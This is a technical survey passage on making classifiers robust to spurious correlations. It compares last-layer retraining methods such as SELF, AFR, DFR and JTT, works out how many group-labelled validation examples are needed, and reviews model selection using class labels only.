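The cost $c$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Computing it doesn't require class labels, so a developer has to label only the $n$ selected examples. SELF then trains the last layer on $D$ with class balancing, starting from the ERM weights because $D$ is too small to train the layer from scratch.

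A simplified model shows why disagreement should point to minority examples. Suppose both models compute the same core feature $\phi_c$ and spurious feature $\phi_s$ and differ only in how they divide a fixed total weight between the two. If $\beta_f$ and $\beta_g$ are their weights on the spurious feature, their outputs differ by

$$|f(x) - g(x)| = |\beta_f - \beta_g| \cdot |\phi_s(x) - \phi_c(x)|.$$

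The two features have the same sign in a majority example, so they partly cancel, and opposite signs in a minority example, so their sizes add up. If both features have size 1, the last factor is 0 for the majority example and 2 for the minority example. Either of the two models can be the one that relies more on the shortcut, whereas JTT needs an early model that does badly on the minority groups.

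The next table compares ways of choosing the examples. "Random" is a control that draws $n$ examples at random and otherwise follows the same procedure.

| Examples for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set, class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Worst errors of the final model | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
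| Largest disagreement with the early model | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Selecting examples by disagreement is the most dependable method. Selecting misclassified examples works on CelebA and MultiNLI but fails badly on CivilComments, where the last layer could fit fewer than 1% of the selected comments. Those comments are probably mislabelled or too hard for a linear layer to learn from.

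On CelebA, SELF beats the plain class-balanced refit by 10.2 points and the random control beats it by 6.5, although the control's results vary a lot between runs (standard deviation 6.4). The plain refit uses fixed settings, while every row from "Random" to "Largest disagreement" uses settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set. The search covers three values of $n$, three learning rates and, for disagreement, three early checkpoints. Some of SELF's advantage may therefore come from tuning with group labels rather than from the examples it selects. On MultiNLI the random control gains almost nothing, so the selection itself seems to matter there.

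Blond men make up only about 2% of the CelebA portraits that SELF selects, compared with 1% of the held-out set, so LaBonte and colleagues conclude that something about the selected examples besides group balance must help. Changing $c$ from the Kullback–Leibler divergence to total variation distance, another standard measure, lowered the CelebA result to 72.9%. They describe SELF as robust to this choice, which is fair for Waterbirds and CivilComments but not for CelebA.

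SELF still performed well when its settings were selected with only 1% of the usual group labels, which meant six labelled examples on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. It kept more of its accuracy than DFR did with equally few labels.

But 99 CelebA portraits contain about one blond man on average, so the measured accuracy for that group is usually 0% or 100%. Six Waterbirds images may contain no waterbird on land. Such coarse scores are of little use for distinguishing good settings from slightly better ones. The more likely explanation is that most candidate settings work reasonably well. This helps someone with few labels only if they already have a sensible list of candidates.

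### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, weight the held-out examples instead of selecting some of them. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains an ERM network on 80% of the training data until it converges. It then runs the other 20% through the network and records the probability $\hat p_i$ that each example's correct class receives. The weight of example $i$ is

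$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$. The last layer, which starts at its ERM weights $\hat w$, then minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert w - \hat w \rVert_2^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is a class-balanced refit. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.05$ has about 37 times the weight of one from the same class at $\hat p = 0.95$. Like JTT, AFR relies on the first model's mistakes, but it uses mistakes on data that model was not trained on, so the first model's training does not have to stop at exactly the right epoch.

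When tuned with group labels, AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on the sixteen-group CivilComments. For a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was the spurious attribute, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

Qiu and colleagues chose $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They also ran AFR without tuning, for a fixed 100 steps with $\lambda = 0$:

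| $\gamma$ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| Tuned with group labels | 90.4% | 82.0% |

Most of these values beat the ERM baselines of 72.6% and 47.2%, which Qiu and colleagues took from Liu and colleagues' comparison. But using the best Waterbirds value on CelebA lowers accuracy by nine points, and using the best CelebA value on Waterbirds lowers it by eight. Without group labels, a developer has no obvious way to tell which kind of dataset they have. The search ranges for the tuned results already reflect this difference, running from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds and from 1 to 3 on CelebA.

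This table also qualifies the claim by Qiu and colleagues that AFR's performance on CelebA hardly depends on $\gamma$. They base that claim on runs where they appear to have picked the best epoch by worst-group accuracy. With the number of steps fixed, the results range from 61.0% to 81.1%. Early stopping with group labels was probably compensating for poor values of $\gamma$.

CelebA is difficult for AFR because the network also does fairly badly on blond women, who far outnumber blond men. A large $\gamma$ gives most of the weight to blond women, and accuracy on non-blond people drops. True group-balanced weights would have given about 86%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to find the best weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. This suggests a limit for any method that weights examples using only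 those two inputs, including JTT.

With very few group labels, AFR does better than DFR on three of the four main benchmarks. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation examples were enough to tune AFR almost as well as the full set, while DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ERM. The labels probably made little difference to AFR's tuning, as in the 1% test of SELF, because the search began at $\gamma = 4$ and most values above that work on Waterbirds.

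### Matching the method to the labels

CelebA is the best guide here because its validation set is about as imbalanced as its training data.

| Group labels available | Method | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to balance the refit | DFR | 87.0% to 88.3% |
| Some, for tuning only | SELF or AFR | 83.9% or 82.0% |
| None | Class-balanced refit with fixed settings | 73.7% to 74.1% |

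Which of the first two rows applies depends on the size of the smallest group. In the experiment that varied the number of blond men, a refit with 23 of them scored below tuned AFR, and one with 46 scored slightly above it. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but DFR is worth trying when a few dozen labelled minority examples are available. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues found that discarding examples until the groups are equal works better than repeating the rare ones, whichever way they had balanced the first network.

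Hill and colleagues also expect that refits without group labels will not outperform DFR. MultiNLI may be an exception, because equal group sizes are not the best balance for that dataset. A refit on the errors of an early-stopped model reached 73.3% there, compared with 70.8% for DFR in the same experiments.

A developer with no group labels can start by checking whether the classes are balanced. If they are very unequal, a class-balanced refit is likely to help and takes little compute. If they are already equal, as in MultiNLI, the refit has nothing to balance, and plain ERM did better on that dataset. None of these methods is a good choice when the training data contain no minority-group examples. LaBonte and colleagues expect theirs to do poorly in that case, and a refit on held-out data from the same source would have no examples that break the correlation.

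## Deciding how many validation examples to label

A developer who tunes by worst-group accuracy needs enough labelled examples in the smallest group to measure it, however large the whole validation set is. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 portraits, but worst-group accuracy usually depends on the 182 portraits of blond men.

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ random examples from that group has a standard error of

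$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About two thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3 percentage points when measured on all 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, 10 points on 13 of them, and 14 points on seven. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

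With seven images, the measured accuracy can take only eight values, 14 points apart. A model with a true accuracy of 85% gets all seven right about a third of the time.

Comparing two models on the same images is often easier than measuring either one, because hard images tend to count against both. Let $d$ be the share of images that exactly one of the models gets right, and $\Delta$ the true difference in accuracy. The standard error of the measured difference is then

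$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

If two models have accuracies of 85% and 80% on 133 images and their errors are unrelated, $d$, the share of images on which they disagree, is 29%, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 4.6 points. If they disagree on only 9% of the images, the standard error is 2.6 points.

### The lowest of several scores and the best of many

Measured worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so it is too low on average. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 85% on each of four groups, with 13 validation examples per group. At least one of the four measurements will usually fall below 85% by chance, and the lowest averages about 75%. With 133 examples per group, the lowest averages about 82%.

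This bias can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 80% on one group and 97% on the other three, so only one group is likely to score lowest. With 13 examples per group, its measured worst-group accuracy averages about 79%. Selection would therefore tend to favour the second model, although its true worst-group accuracy is five points lower than the first model's.

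Searching over many candidates causes an error in the other direction, making the selected candidate's validation score too high. If 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 85% on a group and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 92% on 133 examples. On 13 examples, at least one will almost certainly score 100%. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller in practice.

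### JTT with smaller validation sets

Liu and colleagues tested how few group labels JTT needs by tuning it for worst-group accuracy on the full validation set and on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of it. The counts and standard errors below are estimates that assume each reduced set kept the original group proportions.

| Validation set | Waterbirds on land | Standard error at 85% | JTT on Waterbirds | Blond men | Standard error at 85% | JTT on CelebA |
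|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 133 | 3 points | 86.7% | 182 | 3 points | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 27 | 7 points | 84.0% | 36 | 6 points | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 13 | 10 points | 86.9% | 18 | 8 points | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 7 | 14 points | 76.0% | 9 | 12 points | 82.2% |

The caption to these results says the drop with one twentieth of the validation data is on CelebA, but in the reported numbers it is on Waterbirds. The 1.1-point rise on CelebA is not meaningful, because it amounts to two of the 180 images of blond men in the test set.

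JTT does better here than the standard errors might suggest, probably because there were few candidates and some were much worse than others. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty and two training lengths for the first model. The identical result at three validation set sizes suggests that the same model was selected each time. They also chose among many checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints are often similar, so picking the wrong one may make little difference.

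If two models are compared on seven images, with unrelated errors and ties broken at random, a model with 60% accuracy is chosen over one with 85% accuracy about 15% of the time. A model with 80% accuracy is chosen over the 85% model 41% of the time, which is close to chance. Seven images can therefore rule out a bad setting but cannot reliably identify the best of several good ones. SELF's results with 1% of the labels fit this pattern.

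The experiment is limited because Liu and colleagues report only one figure for each validation set size, with no measure of spread. With a different random seven waterbirds, they might have selected a better or a much worse model. A tenth of the Waterbirds labels also gave a better result than a fifth, which suggests that luck played a part.

### When tuning for the worst group backfires

Tuning for worst-group performance can reduce it if too few validation examples are labelled. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, found this in simulations of multi-group learning, which seeks a single predictor that does well on each of many, possibly overlapping, groups. Their groups were intervals of a single input variable. They arranged the data so that reducing the total loss could increase the loss on a small group, and tuned each method by total loss and by worst-group loss.

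Zhang and colleagues found that tuning by worst-group loss reduced worst-group loss with 26,000 training points but became unreliable with 260. The clearest failure was Sleeping Expert, an older method that makes randomized predictions. Its worst-group loss was higher when it was tuned for worst-group loss than when it was tuned for total loss. The researchers advise tuning for the target metric when validation data are plentiful and say that total loss is often more reliable when they are scarce.

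This advice does not carry over well to strong spurious correlations. When JTT was tuned by average accuracy on the full validation sets, its worst-group test accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning by worst-group accuracy on a twentieth of the labels gave 76.0% and 82.2%, even with only seven or nine minority examples. Average accuracy has little sampling error, but tuning by it did more harm than the noise from so few minority examples.

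A compromise is *average group accuracy*, which gives every group equal weight. With 13 examples in each of four groups at 85% accuracy, its standard error is 5 points, compared with 10 for a single group, and it avoids the downward bias of taking the minimum. But gains on other groups can hide a loss on the worst one. In Delzer and Bender's experiments on blond hair in CelebA, one application of DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

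### Two validation images per minority group

Delzer and Bender ran the most direct test of tuning with very few minority examples. They limited most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. The test sets were much larger, so they could see how well validation scores predicted real performance.

They used five image tasks:

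- **Squares:** synthetic images of a red square. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** portraits with an added watermark whose opacity goes with smiling.
- **CelebA Blond:** the usual hair-colour task.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue images with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts.
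- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious attribute.

The first four datasets have two versions each. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has the usual value of the spurious attribute, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split by the attribute and only the other has a minority group. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, and its smallest group has 117 images, 93 of them in the training set.

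For each of these nine datasets, Delzer and Bender trained one ERM network from random weights and selected its checkpoint by average validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, the network scored 97.5% on the validation set but had a worst-group test accuracy of 1.8%. They then applied five correction methods to the same networks. Two were Group DRO and DFR. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

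- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the image joins the training set with its original label.

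The first four methods need group labels, and Delzer and Bender selected models for these methods by average group accuracy on the validation set. For CFKD, they used the share of altered images on which the teacher agreed that the class had changed. This measure needs no group labels.

If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With four such groups, a single mistake changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. In a symmetric dataset, a model that is right half the time on both minority groups has a one-in-sixteen chance of classifying all four of their validation images correctly. A search over a hundred such models would produce about six that score 100% on the minority groups.

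Validation scores were consistently too high, but their usefulness for ranking models varied. On Squares, P-ClArC had its best validation and test scores at the same layer. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the first layer had the best validation score, but the sixth had the best test score. Delzer and Bender also compared the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores. On symmetric Squares, these models' validation and test scores followed the same general trend, although the top three models tied on validation.

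The size of the search mattered too. RR-ClArC has many settings, including the layer, how the direction is computed, and a penalty strength between 0.1 and ten million. Delzer and Bender tuned only the weight decay for Group DRO, over five values, and used fixed settings for DFR. They think this smaller search protected both methods from settings that scored well by chance and helped make Group DRO's results more consistent.

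### Group labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiments with group labels from *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which maps what influenced the network's prediction for each image and clusters similar maps. A person then has to recognize which clusters correspond to the spurious attribute.

SpRAy took far more manual work than its description suggests. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They already knew which attribute they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

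Even so, the labels were consistently accurate only on Squares. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that contained ten, and only 20% of those assignments were correct. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender, and neither version yielded usable labels.

The table gives average group accuracy on the test set for the five datasets with SpRAy results. CFKD appears once because it uses no group labels.

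| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
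| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

On Follicles with SpRAy labels, the validation scores of the top 20 RR-ClArC models had no meaningful relation to their test scores. Delzer and Bender compare selecting a model by these scores to choosing one at random. The selected model scored 68.8%, worse than the uncorrected network. Follicles has more minority images than the other datasets, so poor label quality is a more likely cause of the failure than too few labels. Of the images that SpRAy labelled as small growing follicles, only 63% were small.

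On CelebA Smiling, bad validation labels did more harm than bad training labels. One of the 20 RR-ClArC models trained with SpRAy labels did about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, but it ranked twelfth by validation score. A developer who has noisy automatic labels and time to check some of them should therefore check the validation set first.

In two rows, Group DRO does better with SpRAy labels than with true labels. More accurate labels should not make a method worse, so differences of about three points in this study may be noise. Each result also starts from a single ERM network, and the tables don't show the spread between runs.

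CFKD ranks first on six of the nine datasets and second on two more when the other methods have true labels. However, Bender co-developed CFKD, and Delzer co-authored a later paper on it. The comparison also favoured CFKD because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups. The other methods had no access to that information. DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, refitted the last layer on 32 training images for most datasets, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already. CFKD's results are promising, but other researchers need to repeat the comparison with human teachers.

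### Using a few labels for training instead

A developer with a few hundred group labels could also use them in the training loss. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, with labels for about 10% of the training data. For Waterbirds, that meant 508 labelled images, with only five from the smallest group.

Their method, Worst-off DRO, extends the Group DRO objective to examples whose group is unknown. It considers every assignment $\hat g$ of examples to groups that agrees with the known labels and roughly matches the expected group sizes. Training then minimizes the loss under the worst of these assignments:

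$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{j} q_j\, L_j(\theta; \hat g).$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed assignments, $L_j$ is the average loss of the examples assigned to group $j$, and the group weights $q_j$ sum to one. If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, this objective is an upper bound on the Group DRO loss with complete labels. In practice, the method tends to place high-loss examples in small groups with large weights.

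| Method | Minority accuracy, Waterbirds | Minority accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 45% |
| Group DRO on the labelled 10% only | 44% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 49% |
| Group DRO with all labels | 83% | 80% |

Group DRO on the labelled examples alone does worse than ERM on all the data, because it discards the 90% of the training set that has no group labels. Worst-off DRO closes only a small part of the gap to training with full group labels. Model selection also used group labels beyond the labelled 10%, because Lokhande and colleagues took the five settings with the best overall accuracy and picked the one with the highest minority accuracy.

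JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with group labels on about 120 validation images and on none of the training images. The two papers trained and tuned their networks differently, so the gap between their results is not a fair measure of either method. It still suggests that a first batch of labels is more useful for validation than for training, which agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' finding that group information matters most for model selection.

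Another option is to train a classifier on the labelled examples to predict the groups of the rest. Lokhande and colleagues decided against this because the classifier would infer sensitive attributes, such as race, that people may have chosen not to reveal. The classifier's errors could also mislead model selection, as SpRAy's errors did.

A more selective training method does not remove the need for validation labels either. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) presents BR-DRO, which gives more weight to high-loss examples but must select them using a simple function of the network's embeddings. Such a function can separate birds by background but cannot single out randomly mislabelled images. BR-DRO's two versions reached about 86% on Waterbirds and between 80% and 81% on CelebA, close to JTT in the same comparison, and did much better than JTT when the training labels were noisy. The paper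 still used some group-labelled validation data for tuning. It also reports decent results on some datasets with only a balanced validation set, but balancing may depend on group information.

### A labelling plan

The plan below is for a developer who has class labels for a large held-out set and suspects a particular spurious attribute. The example is CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group.

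1. **Decide how precise the measurement has to be.** Ruling out bad settings takes far fewer labels than choosing between good ones. For a 90% chance of picking the better of two models, the developer needs roughly $1.64\,(d - \Delta^2)/\Delta^2$ minority examples. That is about 8 for a gap of 25 points if the models disagree on 35% of the group, 31 for a gap of 10 points with 20% disagreement, and 97 for a gap of 5 points with 15% disagreement. A standard error of 5 points, which takes 51 examples at 85% accuracy, is a reasonable first target.

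2. **Label a pilot sample from each class.** About 300 random examples per class give a first estimate of how common each group is. At a true rate of 6%, the sample will contain about 18 minority examples, and the estimate will usually be between 3% and 9%. If the sample contains none, the rate is probably below 1%, and random labelling will be expensive.

3. **Work out how many examples to annotate.** This is the number of minority examples needed divided by their share of the examples being annotated:

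| Target standard error at 85% | Minority examples needed | To annotate at a 1% share | At a 6% share | At a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 13 | 1,300 | 220 | 26 |
| 5 points | 51 | 5,100 | 850 | 102 |
| 3 points | 142 | 14,200 | 2,370 | 284 |

4. **Search within the class that contains the rare group.** Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's validation set but 6% of its blond people. Finding 51 of them takes about 5,600 annotations in the whole set and about 850 among blond people. These are averages, and to be 95% sure of finding 51, the developer should budget for about 1,070. The other class needs a smaller sample, enough to give each of its groups about 51 examples as well.

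5. **Choose the examples at random within each class.** It is tempting to annotate only the examples that a first model gets wrong, because minority examples are more common there. In JTT's error set on CelebA, 9.4% of the examples were blond men, compared with 0.9% of the training data. But accuracy measured on a model's errors says little about its accuracy on the group. Examples found this way are better used for retraining.

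6. **Keep the list of candidates short.** With about 50 minority examples, a dozen clearly different settings are a better use of the labels than hundreds of similar ones. If several candidates are within one standard error of the best, the labels can't separate them reliably, and the developer can choose the one with the highest average group accuracy.

7. **Set aside other labelled examples for the final test.** The winning validation score is likely to be too high. A second set of 51 blond men brings the total to about 1,700 annotated blond portraits. If the selected model then scores 85% on that second set, its true accuracy on blond men is probably between 75% and 95%.

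## Selecting a model with class labels only

Developers who cannot annotate groups usually still have class labels for the validation set. Yang and colleagues make the best case for relying on these labels. They found that selecting models by accuracy on the worst class, instead of the worst group, lowers worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. If that held in all cases, developers could skip most group labelling.

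With $A_y$ for the accuracy on class $y$ and $C$ for the number of classes, the two main scores of this kind are

$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \min_y A_y, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_y A_y.$$

### The SubpopBench comparison

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, selected the best one on validation data and retrained with it using three seeds. They did this with group labels in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. They trained over 10,000 models.

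Yang and colleagues compared selection rules by using each one to pick a checkpoint from every training run. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. The six datasets in the first column are the ones they chose as representative.

| Selection rule | Six datasets | All 12 datasets | CelebA |
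|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 ± 6.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 ± 5.4 |
| Smallest difference between classes | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 ± 9.1 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 13.4 ± 10.4 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 | 18.6 ± 12.0 |

CelebA models lost a mean of 5.0 ± 6.3 points. No checkpoint can beat the oracle, so a spread this large means that some models lost far more than five points.

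These losses come only from choosing when to stop, because every selection rule was applied to the same runs. A second comparison also includes the choice of hyperparameters. There, removing the validation group labels and selecting by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points, averaged over all methods.

F1 scores, which also penalize false positives, did worse. Selecting by macro F1, the average F1 over classes, lost 14.3 points on CelebA, probably because robust models there label more people blond, including more who are not. *Rank2Replace* adds macro F1 to balanced accuracy, but these results suggest balanced accuracy alone might be safer.

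### When class accuracy tracks group accuracy

Suppose a share $\pi$ of a class belongs to its minority group. The accuracy on that class is

$$A_y = (1-\pi)\,A_{\text{majority}} + \pi\,A_{\text{minority}}.$$

Worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group belongs to the worst class and makes up a fair share of it. For example, suppose that 90% of the validation examples belong to a common class and 10% to a rare one, and that 30% of the rare class is a minority group:

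| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common class | 98% | 92% |
| Rare class, majority group | 80% | 90% |
| Rare class, minority group | 50% | 80% |
| Rare class, overall | 71% | 87% |
| Average accuracy | 95.3% | 91.5% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy changes the choice from model A to model B, whose worst-group accuracy is 30 points higher. The rare class has the lowest accuracy and contains the worst group, so worst-class and worst-group accuracy rise together.

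### A counterexample with balanced classes

Now suppose that the two classes are equally large, that each has a 5% minority group, and that a model does equally well on both classes:

| | Majority groups | Minority groups | Each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95% | 90% | 94.75% |
| Model D | 97% | 55% | 94.90% |
| Model E | 99% | 20% | 95.05% |

Worst-group accuracy falls by 70 points from model C to model E, while worst-class accuracy rises by 0.3. Balanced accuracy and average accuracy are identical to worst-class accuracy here, so they also favour model E, the worst model.

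Under the formula, a one-point loss on the majority group cancels a gain of $(1-\pi)/\pi$ points on the minority group. That gain is 19 points in this example, one point in the Waterbirds validation set and about 16 points for the blond class in the CelebA validation set.

CelebA comes close to the counterexample even though its classes are very unequal. Weighting the group accuracies of Liu and colleagues' ERM model by the validation counts gives 86.6% on the blond class, its worst. JTT's worst-class accuracy cannot exceed its average accuracy, which is 88.0%. It is therefore at most 1.4 points higher than ERM's, and may be lower, although JTT's worst-group accuracy is 34 points higher.

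### Class imbalance in the benchmark

The benchmark results depend heavily on how unequal the classes are. In the next table, the class gap is the difference between the shares of the largest and smallest classes. Cramér's V measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the class, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The last two columns show the points lost under each selection rule.

| Dataset | Class gap | Cramér's V | Worst-class accuracy | Average accuracy |
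|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.4 ± 0.8 | 30.9 ± 24.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 19.9 ± 26.0 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.31 | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 18.6 ± 12.0 |
| CivilComments | 0.65 | 0.19 | 3.2 ± 5.2 | 13.7 ± 9.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.9 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 6.3 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.5 ± 3.0 | 1.9 ± 3.3 |
| Waterbirds | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 11.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.97 | 0.32 | 6.9 ± 10.7 | 8.2 ± 11.4 |

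The 1.8 and 15.0 figures come from the datasets in the first six rows. Worst-class accuracy does best on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict deaths from hospital notes. In both datasets, the classes are very unequal in size and the attribute is almost unrelated to the class. Average accuracy fails there mainly because it gives the rare class little weight, which worst-class accuracy corrects. Without these two datasets, the average loss is 2.7 points for worst-class accuracy and 9.8 for average accuracy.

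MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, taken indoors or outdoors. It has a spurious correlation but nearly equal classes, and the two rules differ by only 0.4 points there, as the counterexample would suggest. CXRMultisite combines X-rays from two sources so that the source is correlated with pneumonia. It has the largest class gap, yet switching to worst-class accuracy recovers only 1.3 points.

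Yang and colleagues mark only four of the 12 datasets as having spurious correlations: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CXRMultisite. On these four, selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 3.6 points on average, twice as much as on the other eight, but still much less than the 9.0 points lost by selecting by average accuracy.

### Whether the selected method beats ERM

A method can have a small selection loss and still barely improve on ERM. With no group labels anywhere, JTT has a worst-group accuracy of 60.1% averaged over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. This lead comes entirely from CheXpert, where JTT is 18.7 points ahead. JTT averages 1.5 points behind ERM on the other 11 datasets, and 5.2 points behind on four of them: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

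The JTT results are also unstable. The main comparison gives JTT 51.0% on CivilComments, but a comparison of language models in the same paper gives 69.6% for what appears to be the same set-up. The higher figure would raise JTT's overall average to about 61.7%.

Class balancing helps more. Without group labels, DFR refits the last layer with balanced classes and averages 66.2%. Its gain over ERM comes from Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite, which all have very unequal classes. On the other eight datasets, it does slightly worse than ERM on average.

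These results are compatible with the drops of 10 to 24 points that Idrissi and colleagues found when selecting by average accuracy. Selecting that way also loses 15.0 points in Yang and colleagues' main comparison. In SubpopBench, some methods score low even when an oracle selects the model by test accuracy, which limits how much they can lose. On Waterbirds, JTT reaches 71.2% with no group labels and 72.0% with oracle selection. Both are far below Liu and colleagues' 86.7%, so the 0.8-point loss is weak evidence of how much group labels could have helped.

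### The class-difference rule

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, propose selecting the model whose accuracy is most even across classes. Their score averages the difference over all pairs of classes, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |A_i - A_j|.$$

The rule was developed for BAM, a two-stage method similar to JTT. In the first stage, BAM adds a trainable variable $b_i$ to the network's output for each training example and minimizes $\ell(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i, y_i)$. These variables account for much of the fit on difficult examples, so the network itself learns mostly the easy ones and becomes more biased. BAM then removes the variables, finds the training examples that the network misclassifies, and continues training the same network with those examples upweighted.

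| Method and selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, worst-group accuracy | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, ClassDiff | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| JTT, worst-group accuracy | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT, ClassDiff | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

These losses are small, but group labels had already helped narrow the candidates. For the image datasets, Li and colleagues fixed JTT's learning rate and ℓ2 penalty at the values Liu and colleagues had chosen by worst-group accuracy, and used ClassDiff only to choose the stopping epoch and a few other settings. On Waterbirds, the ClassDiff score fluctuated after about 30 epochs, so they ignored epochs where it had changed by more than ten points since the previous one.

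Li and colleagues prove that if all group accuracies are within $\epsilon$ of each other, ClassDiff is at most $\epsilon$, but the converse is false. All three models in the counterexample have a ClassDiff of zero, and so does a model that guesses at random between two classes. This weakness may explain the rule's worst result in SubpopBench, a loss of 27.2 points on NICO++. NICO++ has 60 classes, and a model that does badly on all of them can have a low ClassDiff. On the other 11 datasets, the rule loses 3.5 points on average.

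However, Li and colleagues tested the symmetric case. They rebuilt Waterbirds with two majority groups of 1,800 images and two minority groups of 200 to 800, and made a similar dataset of cars and trucks joined to handwritten digits. In every experiment, a lower ClassDiff was associated with higher worst-group accuracy. They report only this relationship, not how much accuracy is lost by using the rule on these datasets.

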